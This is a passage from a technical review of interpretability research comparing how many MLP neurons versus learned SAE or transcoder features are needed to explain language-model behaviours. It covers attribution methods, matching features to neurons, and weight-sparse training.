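A gap in this direction is unsurprising, because each neuron writes to nearly every output coordinate. If a neuron's effect on the verb were spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, a circuit of output coordinates would need 2,048 of them to preserve half the effect, while a circuit of MLP activations would need only that one neuron.

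The MLP activations still needed somewhat larger circuits than the SAE features did. This changed when Arora and colleagues replaced the attribution method.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest gradient estimate uses the gradient at a single point, so it fails when the gradient changes between one prompt's activation and the other's. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points instead:

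1. Record the activation $h_i(x)$ on the original prompt and $h_i(x')$ on its partner.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but set the activation to values that move from $h_i(x')$ to $h_i(x)$ in $n$ equal steps.
3. At each step, use a backward pass to compute the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation.
4. Average the gradients and multiply by the total change in activation.

With $\Delta h_i = h_i(x) - h_i(x')$, the score is

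$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta h_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\right|_{h_i(x') + \frac{k}{n}\Delta h_i} .$$

Neurons in the same layer don't feed into one another, so one can move them all at once and compute their scores together.

For example, suppose that two neurons in a layer both go from 0 to 2, and that the metric is the sum of their activations, capped at 2. On the original prompt the sum is 4, so small changes don't affect the metric and the gradient is zero. The simplest estimate uses this gradient and gives both neurons a score of zero. Overwriting either neuron alone with 0 also leaves the metric at 2. But if both neurons move together from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. Each neuron's score is its change times the average gradient, $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the two scores add up to the true change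 of 2.

Greater accuracy takes more computing time. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, and each step needs its own backward pass. Neurons in different layers feed into one another, so computing time also grows with the depth of the model. Ten steps can still miss abrupt changes in the gradient, and gradients in deep networks tend to be noisy.

### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. The method changes how that pass treats certain operations so that earlier layers receive the right total amount of credit. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons.

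A fact about scaling explains why the ordinary gradient gets this total wrong. If multiplying the input of a function $f$ by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$, then

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = k\,f(x) .$$

Multiplying each input by its gradient therefore distributes exactly $f(x)$ among the inputs only if $k = 1$. For the normalisation before each layer, $k$ is almost 0 because doubling the input barely changes the output, so nearly all the credit disappears. For the product of the two readings in a gated MLP, $k$ is 2 if we ignore the activation function, so the credit doubles.

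RelP corrects both errors as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt, and record the attention weights, the number by which each normalisation step divides, and the factor $1/(1+e^{-z})$ in each Swish function.
2. Treat all of these as constants in the backward pass.
3. Wherever a gated MLP multiplies its two readings, halve the gradient that goes back through each of them. This is called the half rule.
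4. Multiply the resulting coefficient for each neuron by $\Delta h_i$.

If a neuron's gate reading is 4, its up reading is 3, and the Swish factor is fixed at 1, the product is 12. Its gradient is 3 with respect to the gate reading and 4 with respect to the up reading, so the two readings receive $4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 = 24$ units of credit. The half rule halves each gradient, so each reading receives 6 units and the total is the correct 12. Without the rule, credit that passes back through ten gated MLPs would be 1,024 times too large. Neurons in early layers would then rank too high, because their effects pass through the most MLPs on the way to the output.

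Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it gives a score of zero to any neuron that affects the answer only by changing which tokens a later head attends to. But RelP uses constant weights only for scoring. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues ran the original model, in which attention works normally.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with the measured effects of overwriting activations in eight models, using a task where the model completes a sentence with the right person's name. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated with the measured effects at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the simplest gradient estimate. But they summed the scores over all the coordinates of each vector, so the test doesn't show how well RelP ranks single neurons.

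Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the MIB benchmark, where circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs. There it did no better than a method based on the simplest gradient estimate. Both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients.

### How the attribution method changes the count

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement task, and neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues had changed only the order in which they added neurons to the circuit, keeping the same model, sentences and neurons as before.

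Suppose a behaviour depends on five neurons, and a noisy method ranks them 1st, 2nd, 4th, 9th and 60th. A circuit made of the top-ranked neurons must then contain 60 to include all five. The other 55 are there because of errors in the scores.

RelP helped neurons more than it helped features. It slightly improved circuits of SAE features for MLP outputs, but not those for the residual stream. Features may have gained less because an SAE gathers an effect into a few features with large scores, which even a noisy method can find. The conclusion that neurons do as well as features rests on comparing two upper bounds, and better attribution methods could lower both.

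The attribution method doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated three of the four agreement tasks in Pythia-70M, again using coordinates of the outputs and the residual stream. RelP made the circuits more faithful, but they still needed roughly 1,500 coordinates to explain half of the behaviour. The table compares the results.

| Model | Unit | Attribution method | Circuit size |
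|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features and errors | Integrated gradients | Under 100 for most of the behaviour |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | Integrated gradients | About 1,500 for half |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | RelP | Still roughly 1,500 for half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP outputs | Integrated gradients | About 100 times as large as for MLP activations |
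| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations | Integrated gradients | Somewhat larger than for SAE features |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP activations | RelP | About 200 for nearly perfect scores |

The figures of 1,500 and 200 are not directly comparable, because the Pythia circuits combine units from attention, MLPs and the residual stream, while the Llama circuits contain only MLP neurons and leave all the attention heads working normally. The figure of 200 therefore covers only the MLP part of a larger mechanism.

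The Llama results did not depend on having pairs of sentences. Arora and colleagues also scored each unit against a baseline of zero, using only the original prompts. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other coordinates, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This held for both mean and zero ablation.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. Arora and colleagues later looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

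They applied RelP with a baseline of zero to the sum of the five largest logits, and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. This produced the list of 257 neurons. The 23 that they selected from it, using automatic descriptions, form these groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

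The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Arora and colleagues call the match striking because the model and units were different, but it is less striking given that they chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew the earlier result. Among 257 neurons, some would probably fit such categories anyway.

The steering experiments are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied all the activations in a group by a number $\alpha$ between $-4$ and 4 and looked at the model's most likely answer. They picked one value of $\alpha$ for each group, which makes it easier to find an effect. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if these neurons represent the result of the first step. Steering each of the other groups also changed the answer in a way that fit its label, except for "state", which didn't change it at all.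 The six "state" neurons may be unnecessary for this question, or other neurons may do the same job.

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had a large effect by itself. It belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. On most of 50 questions of the same kind, varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron thus controls whether the model takes the second step, across many states. Other neurons still have to supply the name of the right capital, so the second step doesn't consist of this neuron alone.

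### What the neuron counts leave out

The agreement sentences are short and follow fixed templates. Within a template, the model only has to determine whether one noun is singular or plural. Two or three hundred neurons suffice for this, but that number may be a poor guide to how many a behaviour in ordinary text needs.

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from the Dallas circuit by hand. These neurons were active on every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to carry no information about the task. They entered the circuit because a baseline of zero gives a neuron credit for its entire activation, even if that activation never changes. With paired sentences, such a neuron has a $\Delta h_i$ near zero and drops out. The manual removal therefore affects the count of 257 but should not affect the count of 200.

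The count of 200 treats a neuron at two token positions as two units. In a list of the highest-scoring units for "The secretaries near the cars", eight of the 14 neurons at the word "secretaries" appear again at "near" or "cars". Neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects in English, appears at all three words and so counts three times. The number of distinct neurons must therefore be lower than 200, but how much lower depends on the sentence.

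The SAE circuits, by contrast, look smaller than they are, because Arora and colleagues followed the earlier practice of counting an SAE's error as one unit, and in Llama each error is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The neurons matched the SAE circuits despite this disadvantage. On the other hand, the features came from ready-made SAEs, and the agreement experiments didn't include transcoders, which did best in the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues.

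Even 200 neurons are too many to understand at a glance, and Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation. The automatic descriptions of the neurons don't always help. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description mentions "words indicating qualities or categories". In an appendix on addition, one neuron matters when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years and US presidents.

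Including the connections between neurons makes the explanation longer still. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. They call for better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

Learned features have the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues report that their pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and they too sort the nodes into groups by hand. They also wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active for all 12. Larger transcoders had more specific features, so the number of features behind "during" depends on the size of the transcoder, while the number of neurons in a model is fixed.

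### Whether the privileged basis explains the result

Arora and colleagues hypothesise that MLP activations give smaller circuits because they have a privileged basis, and they refer readers to appendix F for further analysis.

In that appendix, the integrated gradients scores of MLP activations are more widely spread and have more extreme values than those of the other coordinates, so a few top neurons account for more of the total effect. The high scores of MLP activations are also distributed fairly evenly over the layers, while those of MLP outputs are concentrated in the last two. The appendix also lists neurons from a 500-unit circuit and shows that many respond to grammatical number or verb forms.

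These results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it. The scores show that the effect is concentrated in few neurons, which is nearly the same as saying that the circuits are small, but they don't show why it is concentrated. MLP activations and MLP outputs also differ in more than the activation function. There are 14,336 activations and only 4,096 output coordinates, and every output coordinate mixes the contributions of all the neurons.

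A direct test would rotate the MLP activations at random and count again. The rotated layer would have the same number of units and the same information, but different axes. Suppose one neuron's activation changes by 2 and the metric's gradient with respect to it is 1, while a second neuron's change and gradient are both 0. Multiplying change by gradient gives scores of 2 and 0, so the circuit has one unit. After a 45-degree rotation, the changes are $(1.41, 1.41)$, the gradients are $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the scores are 1 and 1, so the circuit has two units. If circuits in a real model grew much larger after a random rotation, that would show that the neuron axes are special for this behaviour. If they stayed the same size, the privileged basis could not explain why they are small.

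Arora and colleagues speculate that gated MLPs let a model fit in more features while keeping activations sparse. Llama 3.1 and both Gemma 2 models have gated MLPs, so their results can't separate the effect of gating from that of an activation function alone. A first step would be to run the same comparison on the MLP activations of Pythia-70M, which has no gates. This would require no new training, but it wouldn't establish what caused any special axes, since the Adam optimiser might also favour them.

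## Matching learned features to individual neurons

If neuron circuits and feature circuits are about equally small, this may be because many learned features are effectively individual neurons. One can check this for transcoders, because a transcoder feature has input and output weights, as a neuron does.

### Thresholded neurons and learned features

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, evaluated MLP neurons with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They tested the neurons both unmodified and with all but the ten largest activations at each token set to zero. One test scores how well automatic descriptions predict a unit's activations. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, transcoder features scored 0.79, SAE features 0.78, neurons limited to the top ten activations 0.77 and unmodified neurons 0.71.

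The neurons of an untrained model scored 0.68, so all these scores lie in a narrow range. Thresholding made neurons about as easy to describe as features, but the ten neurons then explained only 16 per cent of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70 per cent for the SAE.

One of the researchers also judged 50 random units of each kind without knowing where they came from. Similar numbers of each kind represented a concept: 8 neurons, 9 thresholded neurons, 9 SAE features and 11 transcoder features. Another 16 transcoder features and 6 neurons responded to simple patterns such as a particular word, so 27 transcoder features had a clear meaning, compared with 14 neurons.

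Although the scores were similar, few transcoder features closely matched a neuron. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of features and neurons by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Only 3.2 per cent of the 16,384 features had a cosine above 0.9 with some neuron, and 66 per cent had no cosine above 0.3 with any neuron. The transcoder may have split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the MLP doesn't use.

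These figures probably understate the overlap. A feature that is active once in a million tokens counts as much as one that is active all the time. The figures also exclude any feature that represents a neuron's negative activations, because the feature's output vector points opposite to the neuron's and their cosine is close to $-1$.

### The matching rule

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a matching rule that avoids both problems. Let $e_j$ be the input weights of transcoder feature $j$ and $d_j$ its output vector. A gated neuron has one input direction for each sign of its activation, so they compared each feature with two candidates per neuron:

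| Sign of the neuron's activation | Compare $e_j$ with | Compare $d_j$ with |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | $g_i + u_i$ | $v_i$ |
| Negative | $g_i - u_i$ | $-v_i$ |

A feature counts as a "neuron feature" if both cosines exceed a threshold for the same neuron and sign. The threshold is 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others.

Chance could not produce such matches. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best of 20,480 random candidates would reach only about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also formed a cluster distinct from the other features. But a matched feature can still differ substantially from its neuron, since at a cosine of 0.7 only 49 per cent of the feature's squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

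### A small part of the dictionary, a large part of the activity

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the rule to 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of neuron features in eight of them. The first two columns of figures are for a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model, with a threshold of 0.6. The last two each average over one half of the model, with a threshold of 0.7.

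| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, first half | Share of activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5 | 47.1 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 46 | 55 |
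| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 24 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0 | 38.0 | 10 | 25 |

Neuron features are a minority in every dictionary, but they are active much more often than the others. In Gemma 3 4B, they make up 8.9 per cent of the features and account for 63.8 per cent of the activations, so a neuron feature is active on average about 18 times as often as another feature.

Whether neuron features make up over half of activations in late layers depends on the measure. They do in ten of the 13 transcoders at the single layer with the looser threshold, but in only seven when averaged over the second half of the layers with the stricter one. The share in early layers also varies between models. In Gemma 3 4B, it rises from almost zero in the first layers to over half by the middle, but in Qwen 3 14B it already averages 46 per cent in the first half.

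The share of activations that come from neuron features also depends on how the transcoder was trained. The Gemma transcoders in the table come from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and use JumpReLU, an activation function that keeps every feature whose activation is above its own learned threshold. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the layer with the 63.8 per cent figure. In their TopK transcoders, which keep the 64 largest activations at each token, neuron features accounted for only 13 to 25 per cent of activations at a threshold of 0.7.

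For circuit sizes, the share of neuron features that matters is their share among the features that affect an answer. Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits for up to 200 prompts in each of nine models. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40 per cent of the circuit's features in every model except Llama 3.2 1B, where the share was about 38 per cent. In the first third, the share was never above 33 per cent. A researcher who uses a transcoder to trace the late part of a mechanism is therefore often still counting neurons.

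A neuron feature behaves like its neuron with the weaker activations removed. It is usually active when the neuron is strongly active, but in Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

Features from SAEs trained on MLP outputs resemble neurons less than transcoder features do. In one SAE that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, neuron features accounted for 19 per cent of activations even with a threshold of 0.5. This is plausible because an SAE receives only the layer's output and has to infer which vectors the layer added up, while a transcoder also receives the input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested the difference in a model whose MLP output is, by construction, a sum of a few neurons' output vectors. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and the closest learned features was about 53 per cent higher for transcoders than for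 SAEs.

### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output without computing it the same way. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in ordinary text. The functions $y = x_1$ and $y = x_2$ then give the same output on such text, but they respond differently if someone changes $x_1$ alone.

The Jacobian captures this difference. It is the matrix of partial derivatives

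$$J_{ab} = \frac{\partial y_a}{\partial x_b} ,$$

which describes how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. For the two functions above, the Jacobians are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose cosine is zero. For a transcoder at a given token, the Jacobian is a sum over the active features,

$$J = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} d_j\, e_j^{\top} ,$$

so one can also calculate the part that comes from neuron features alone.

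Shabalin and Piotrowski flattened the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP into vectors and took the cosine between them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for all the other features. Those other features account for at least a third of the activations in that layer, so their low cosine isn't just because there are few of them.

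A cosine of 0.3 is low even for the whole transcoder. Keeping the same number of the MLP's own neurons at each token, without any training, gave cosines 0.1 to 0.2 higher in late layers. So the features that match no neuron help predict the layer's output, but they are of little use for predicting how it responds to small changes in its input. The test doesn't cover large changes, such as an ablation.

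### Features that return after retraining

If a dictionary finds real parts of a model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should find the same parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' input weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their output vectors did too.

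Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs. It was larger for an older type of SAE that uses a ReLU and a penalty on large activations.

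Features that don't recur across seeds can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activations well. The number of features in a circuit about legal text could therefore change with the random seed, even though the language model is the same. Neuron counts don't have this problem. Only 1 to 5 per cent of GPT-2's neurons recur across seeds, but that result came from retraining the language model itself.

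Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They called a feature stable if a second training run produced a close match for it.

| Features in the dictionary | Stable features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
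| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as large little more than doubled the number of stable features. The million-feature dictionary had 22,000 of them, close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons, but only 10,500 of those features matched a neuron. Features that matched a neuron were far more likely to be stable. In the largest dictionary, 91 per cent of them were, compared with about 1 per cent of the others.

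A different training method weakens the link between stability and neurons. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 could be neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the other stable features, which number at least 54,000. These features are hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP.

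An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream. Features that almost never reappeared across runs had little effect on the model's predictions, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Different runs often seemed to produce different axes for the same subspace.

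For example, suppose one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has features along

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2) .$$

These three directions are also perpendicular and span the same space. But the largest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is $\tfrac23$, so the two SAEs share no features at a threshold of 0.7. In this example, the number of dimensions is reproducible, but the individual features are as arbitrary as the axes of a linear layer.

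### Arithmetic and line breaks

Two previously studied mechanisms illustrate the matching. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, Shabalin and Piotrowski started from the 28 neurons in layer 18 and looked for transcoder features that write to the same answer directions. Using the original score and threshold, they found 50, 48 and 87 features in three dictionaries.

In the dictionary with 87 features, the output vectors of 63 each closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent, almost as much as zeroing the neurons. But removing only the 63 close matches left accuracy at 75.2 per cent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

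Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as products of incomplete training, but these features seem to matter more than that. Removing the two groups together causes a drop of 64 percentage points, far more than the roughly 19 expected from adding their separate effects. The weaker features may be able to partly compensate when the close matches are removed, as duplicate neurons can.

The line-break case concerns how a model detects that a line of text is about to end. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are each most active at a certain number of characters from the start of a line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, using passages of *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to lines of 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, seven of the eight clearest position features each peaked at the same position as a single neuron, and most of the seven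 also matched that neuron by weights.

These eight were the cleanest examples. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a preferred position, and only 27 of them were neuron features. Some neurons also had more than one matching feature. In layer 21, two features matched the same side of one neuron but peaked at slightly different positions, so counting features instead of neurons may count one detector twice.

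### Word pairs and the colour red

Learned features do much better than neurons at representing word pairs such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common pairs in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. For each pair, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished the pair from text containing only one of its words, then looked at the text that activated each unit most. This text contained the pair in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and 0.0 per cent for neurons.

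A classifier that combined eight of the neurons detected the pairs almost perfectly, so the neurons do carry the information, as one would expect if phrases share neurons. But the transcoder has a separate unit for most of the pairs, and a count of features should ideally be based on such units.

Not every transcoder has this advantage. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder passed the same test for only 2.6 per cent of the pairs. One trained so that the first part of its dictionary also works by itself passed for 21.7 per cent. On 113 broader classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or a programming language, the best single neuron did slightly better on average than the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested.

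Features may share neurons less in models that have more neurons. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. It has about 92,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. Its neurons passed the word-pair test for 20.1 per cent of the pairs. This fits the theory that a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, but the two models differ in many other ways.

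Sharing also occurs in late layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active that have something to do with it:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" but also to "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to words that look or sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

None of these neurons is specific to "red", though together they narrow the meaning down. One of the TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The output vector of one such feature had a cosine of 0.85 with a mixture of four neurons, mainly 5039 and 7405, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. For this step, that transcoder gives a clearer unit than any neuron. But the only relevant features in the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer matched the three neurons, and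 one of these features had the same two meanings as its neuron, "red" and "transparent".

Neurons are also harder to interpret at weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a new text activated. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when the texts came from the whole range.

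### Predicting the answer without rebuilding the layer

In a replacement model, researchers swap every MLP for a sparser approximation and check whether the model still works. One can measure the result in two ways. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|y - \hat y|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|y - \bar y|^2} ,$$

where $y$ is the true MLP output, $\bar y$ its average and $\hat y$ the approximation. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

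$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t} ,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the original and the replacement model give to the next token $t$. Lower is better for both.

The two measures can disagree because later layers don't use all parts of the MLP output equally. Suppose an output has two independent components, one with a standard deviation of 10 that has no effect on the next token, and one with a standard deviation of 1 that determines it. An approximation that gets only the first component right has an FVU of $1/101$, or about 0.01, but can't predict the token. One that gets only the second right has an FVU of about 0.99 and predicts the token perfectly.

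Something similar happened when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token. Without any correction, the pruned neurons were worse than transcoders on both measures, and in Gemma 3 4B their FVU was above 1, worse than always guessing the average. The researchers then trained a linear map $W$ for each layer and applied it to the pruned output:

$$\hat y = W\sum_{i \in K} h_i v_i + b = \sum_{i \in K} h_i\,(W v_i) + b .$$

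Here $K$ is the set of neurons kept at that token. With this map, the pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their FVU was still substantially higher.

On the right-hand side, each neuron keeps its activation, but the map changes its output vector from $v_i$ to $W v_i$. The map can make up for predictable effects of the thousands of weak activations that pruning removes, and for the extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP. It can't restore information that only the removed neurons carried.

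So the neurons' activations contain most of what the model needs for its next prediction, but the units in this replacement model are no longer quite the original neurons. The comparison may also favour these units, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such tuning for the transcoders. A transcoder with the same extra training might well do better too. The transcoder's lower FVU is an advantage for anyone who wants to explain everything the layer writes, including parts that matter only for other prompts.

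### How dictionary width changes the count

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and this choice changes feature counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three features in its place, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. This is called feature splitting. A mechanism that reads base64 would contain one feature or three, depending on the SAE.

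Larger SAEs also learn features that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues distinguished new features from duplicates by inserting single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature was new if it improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, and duplicated information already there if it made the reconstruction worse. Both kinds occurred in GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, so the feature count from a small or large dictionary can't simply be rescaled.

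Third, a large SAE can merge features. For example, if every input is a circle, square or triangle coloured red, green or blue, a small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. Training favours the nine combined features because it rewards having fewer active features.

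| What one counts | Small SAE | Large SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Features active for one blue square | 2 | 1 |
| Features needed for all nine combinations | 6 | 9 |

For the same model, the wider dictionary gives a smaller circuit for one prompt and a larger one for the whole behaviour. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first and found real features that behave like combinations. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

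The transcoder's starting weights also affect the dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized each feature at a neuron's input direction, 92 per cent of the features still had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron's input direction after training, compared with 11 per cent with random initialization. At one sparsity setting, the FVU was 0.209 with neuron initialization and 0.195 with random initialization. Very different dictionaries can therefore approximate the same MLP almost equally well, and the share of neuron features depends partly on how one trains the transcoder.

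### Which errors a feature count can correct

Feature counts are most useful where several neurons clearly work together to detect one thing, as they do for word pairs in early layers. A feature for "social security" replaces several neurons that each also respond to many other phrases, and a feature for "red" isolates one of the things neuron 5039 responds to. A transcoder should also merge exact copies of a neuron, because one feature can write the sum of their output vectors and training favors fewer active features.

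In late layers, there is often less to correct because so many of the active features are individual neurons. Because of this overlap, a neuron count and a transcoder count are not independent measurements in those layers, even when they agree. The overlap explains only part of the agreement in the subject–verb experiments, whose features came from SAEs on outputs and the residual stream, not from transcoders.

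A feature count doesn't correct for neurons that work together as one larger unit. The 28 addition neurons form six groups, but the three dictionaries replaced them with 48 to 87 features, which is even further from six. A feature count also can't give a mechanism a single size, because the count depends on the seed and the width of the dictionary. A researcher can report how much the count varies across several dictionaries and how many of the features recur in each. If a circuit has 40 features in one dictionary and 90 in another, reporting the range is more honest than reporting either figure alone, but the range still measures the size of a description rather than the number of parts in the model.

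## Evidence from the weights: sparse training and parameter decomposition

Neuron counts and feature counts both measure a mechanism by the activations it uses. Some researchers look at the weights instead, because explaining a neuron mostly means explaining its connections. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, and few if any of them are exactly zero.

### Training with most weights at zero

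In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding almost all weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again because the optimiser kept computing updates for it.

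They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quote at the end of a string. They found the circuit for each task as follows:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is an MLP neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual-stream coordinate.
2. Mean-ablate every node whose switch is off, using averages over the training data.
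3. Train the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node that is on.
4. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which means that the right continuation typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent.

The circuit's connections are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. Choosing nodes with trained switches gave much smaller circuits than ranking them by a gradient-based attribution score.

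The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. Only two of the nodes are MLP neurons, both in the first layer. One detects an opening quote of either kind, and the other distinguishes double quotes from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them.

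The neuron count can depend heavily on what researchers do after pruning. Gao and colleagues' simplified circuit for closing nested lists contains no MLP neurons, because they removed 48 from the final MLP and multiplied one residual-stream value by a constant to compensate. They checked that the removed parts were probably redundant, but they warn that rescaling can hide superposition.

### Why a neuron with few connections is a better unit

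Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

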